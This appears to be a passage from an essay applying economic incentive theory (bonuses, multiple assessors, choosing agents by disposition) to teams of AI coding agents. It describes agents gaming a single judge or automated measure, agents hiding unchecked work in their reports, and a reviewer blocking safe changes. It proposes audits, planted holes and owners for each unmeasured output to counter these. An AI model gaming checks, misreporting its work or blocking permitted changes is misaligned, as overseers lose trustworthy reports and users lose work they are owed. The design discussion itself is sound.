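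Firms do not base bonuses on judgement alone, because an employer could deny that the work was good and keep the bonus, and no court could check. Workers will trust the promise of a bonus only if the firm would lose more in future cooperation by breaking it than it would save. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) conclude that a sufficiently good metric can make such promises impossible to keep, because the firm could manage well without its workers' trust. A training reward avoids this problem because the company saves nothing by withholding it.

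For AI agents, the main limit is the quality of the judge. If the author's reward depends on one assessor's opinion, training will teach the author to please that assessor. Baker and colleagues suggest using several assessors with different biases, because work that appeals to one assessor's biases is less likely to please them all. Kadam's review of 628 studies of AI-written code likewise found that optimising a single automated measure of quality invites gaming, including fixes that satisfied an analysis program but not human reviewers. Language models from the same family may share biases, so the company should mix families and have people rate some of the work.

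An assessor can also correct the metric instead of adding a second one. Suppose an expert sees afterwards that a job's tests were twice as easy to pass as usual for the same real progress, so μ was 2. The best weight on that job's test score is then half the usual one. The company has to halve A rather than the rewards, because standardising the rewards cancels any change of scale.

### Choosing an agent for its dispositions

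Some decisions cannot be split between jobs. For these, the firm can hire a manager who already favours the poorly measured activity, as in the model by Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, work out how far that preference should exceed the firm's own. In the simplest case, the ideal extra preference, as a share of the resource that the manager divides, is

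(ρ1 − ρ2) ÷ (3c + k).

ρ1 and ρ2 measure how closely each activity's score follows its value, c is how much the manager dislikes departing from its preferred split, and k is how much the firm loses by departing from its own. If c and k are both 1 and the test score is perfect, the ideal extra preference for security is a quarter when the security score is uncorrelated with value, as in the earlier example, an eighth when the correlation is 0.5, and zero when it is 1. So a company that improves its security checks should also choose a less security-minded agent.

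The firm should hire a manager who shares its preferences when both scores are perfect, when both are useless, or when the manager knows nothing the firm does not. Chaigneau and Sahuguet use the theory to explain why firms committed to environmental and social goals hire executives who care about those goals but pay them little for meeting the goals. Critics have called these weak pay incentives window dressing.

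Applying this to language models is an inference, because it assumes that a model's trained dispositions work like a manager's preferences. A coding agent with a habit of checking security would help with the part of security that depends on how the code is written, which no reviewer can take over. The same habit would be useful in a coordinator that splits a token budget between new features and security.

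Dispositions are hard to judge from outside the team. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between single agent and team on one task and the smallest on another. The company should therefore test each candidate in its intended role, with its intended teammates, on work like the company's own, and repeat the test after any further training.

### Assigning owners in the example team

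The company can start with a short specification that lists the three unmeasured outputs and what to do when one conflicts with the test score or the deadline. The company can then assign an owner to each output.

| Output | Owner | Owner's reward | Sign that the arrangement is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The reviewer, with power to block the change | No share of the test or time score; points for verdicts backed by evidence and for finding planted holes | The reviewer misses more planted holes, or approves changes without running the finished program |
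| Maintainability | A fourth agent with its own token budget | Flat, or based on occasional ratings by several experts | Later changes to the same files take more and more tokens |
| Honest reporting | Each agent, for its own work | No deduction for admitting that something is unchecked; a deduction if the logs contradict the report | Agents stop admitting gaps, while audits still find unchecked work |

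Maintainability needs its own agent. The planted holes make security a measured output, so a reviewer responsible for both would gain by using its tokens to look for holes. This fourth agent can be a fresh copy of the same model, as long as it has its own budget and its weights do not change when the company trains the others. It should return to the code regularly. Kadam describes a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, which usually become wordier and worse structured. Instructions about quality improved the initial code but did not slow the decline.

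Every agent has to report honestly on its own work, because the tester is best placed to report which tests it skipped and the reviewer is best placed to report which files it did not read. The company's own software should compare their reports with the logs, and frequent audits should back this up, including some that do not rely on what the agents report.

The reviewer needs the power to stop a change, and the safety lead in the sepsis experiment could also edit any file. An agent with that much access can damage its teammates' work, so the company should log every edit and rerun the tests afterwards. A reviewer with no share of the time score may also block too many changes, since delay doesn't lower its score. The company can include changes it knows are safe among the planted cases and deduct points when the reviewer blocks them.

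When planted holes start to get through, the company can find the cause by giving the same changes to a single agent with the same total token budget. If the single agent catches the holes and the team does not, the fault probably lies in how the team divides the work, and the company should check whether the reviewer ran the finished program and had the authority to act on what it saw. If the single agent misses them too, the model may lack the skill or disposition to catch them, and the company should try another model. If the reviewer caught similar holes before the latest round of training, the company should suspect the training reward and return to the earlier copy while it corrects the weights.
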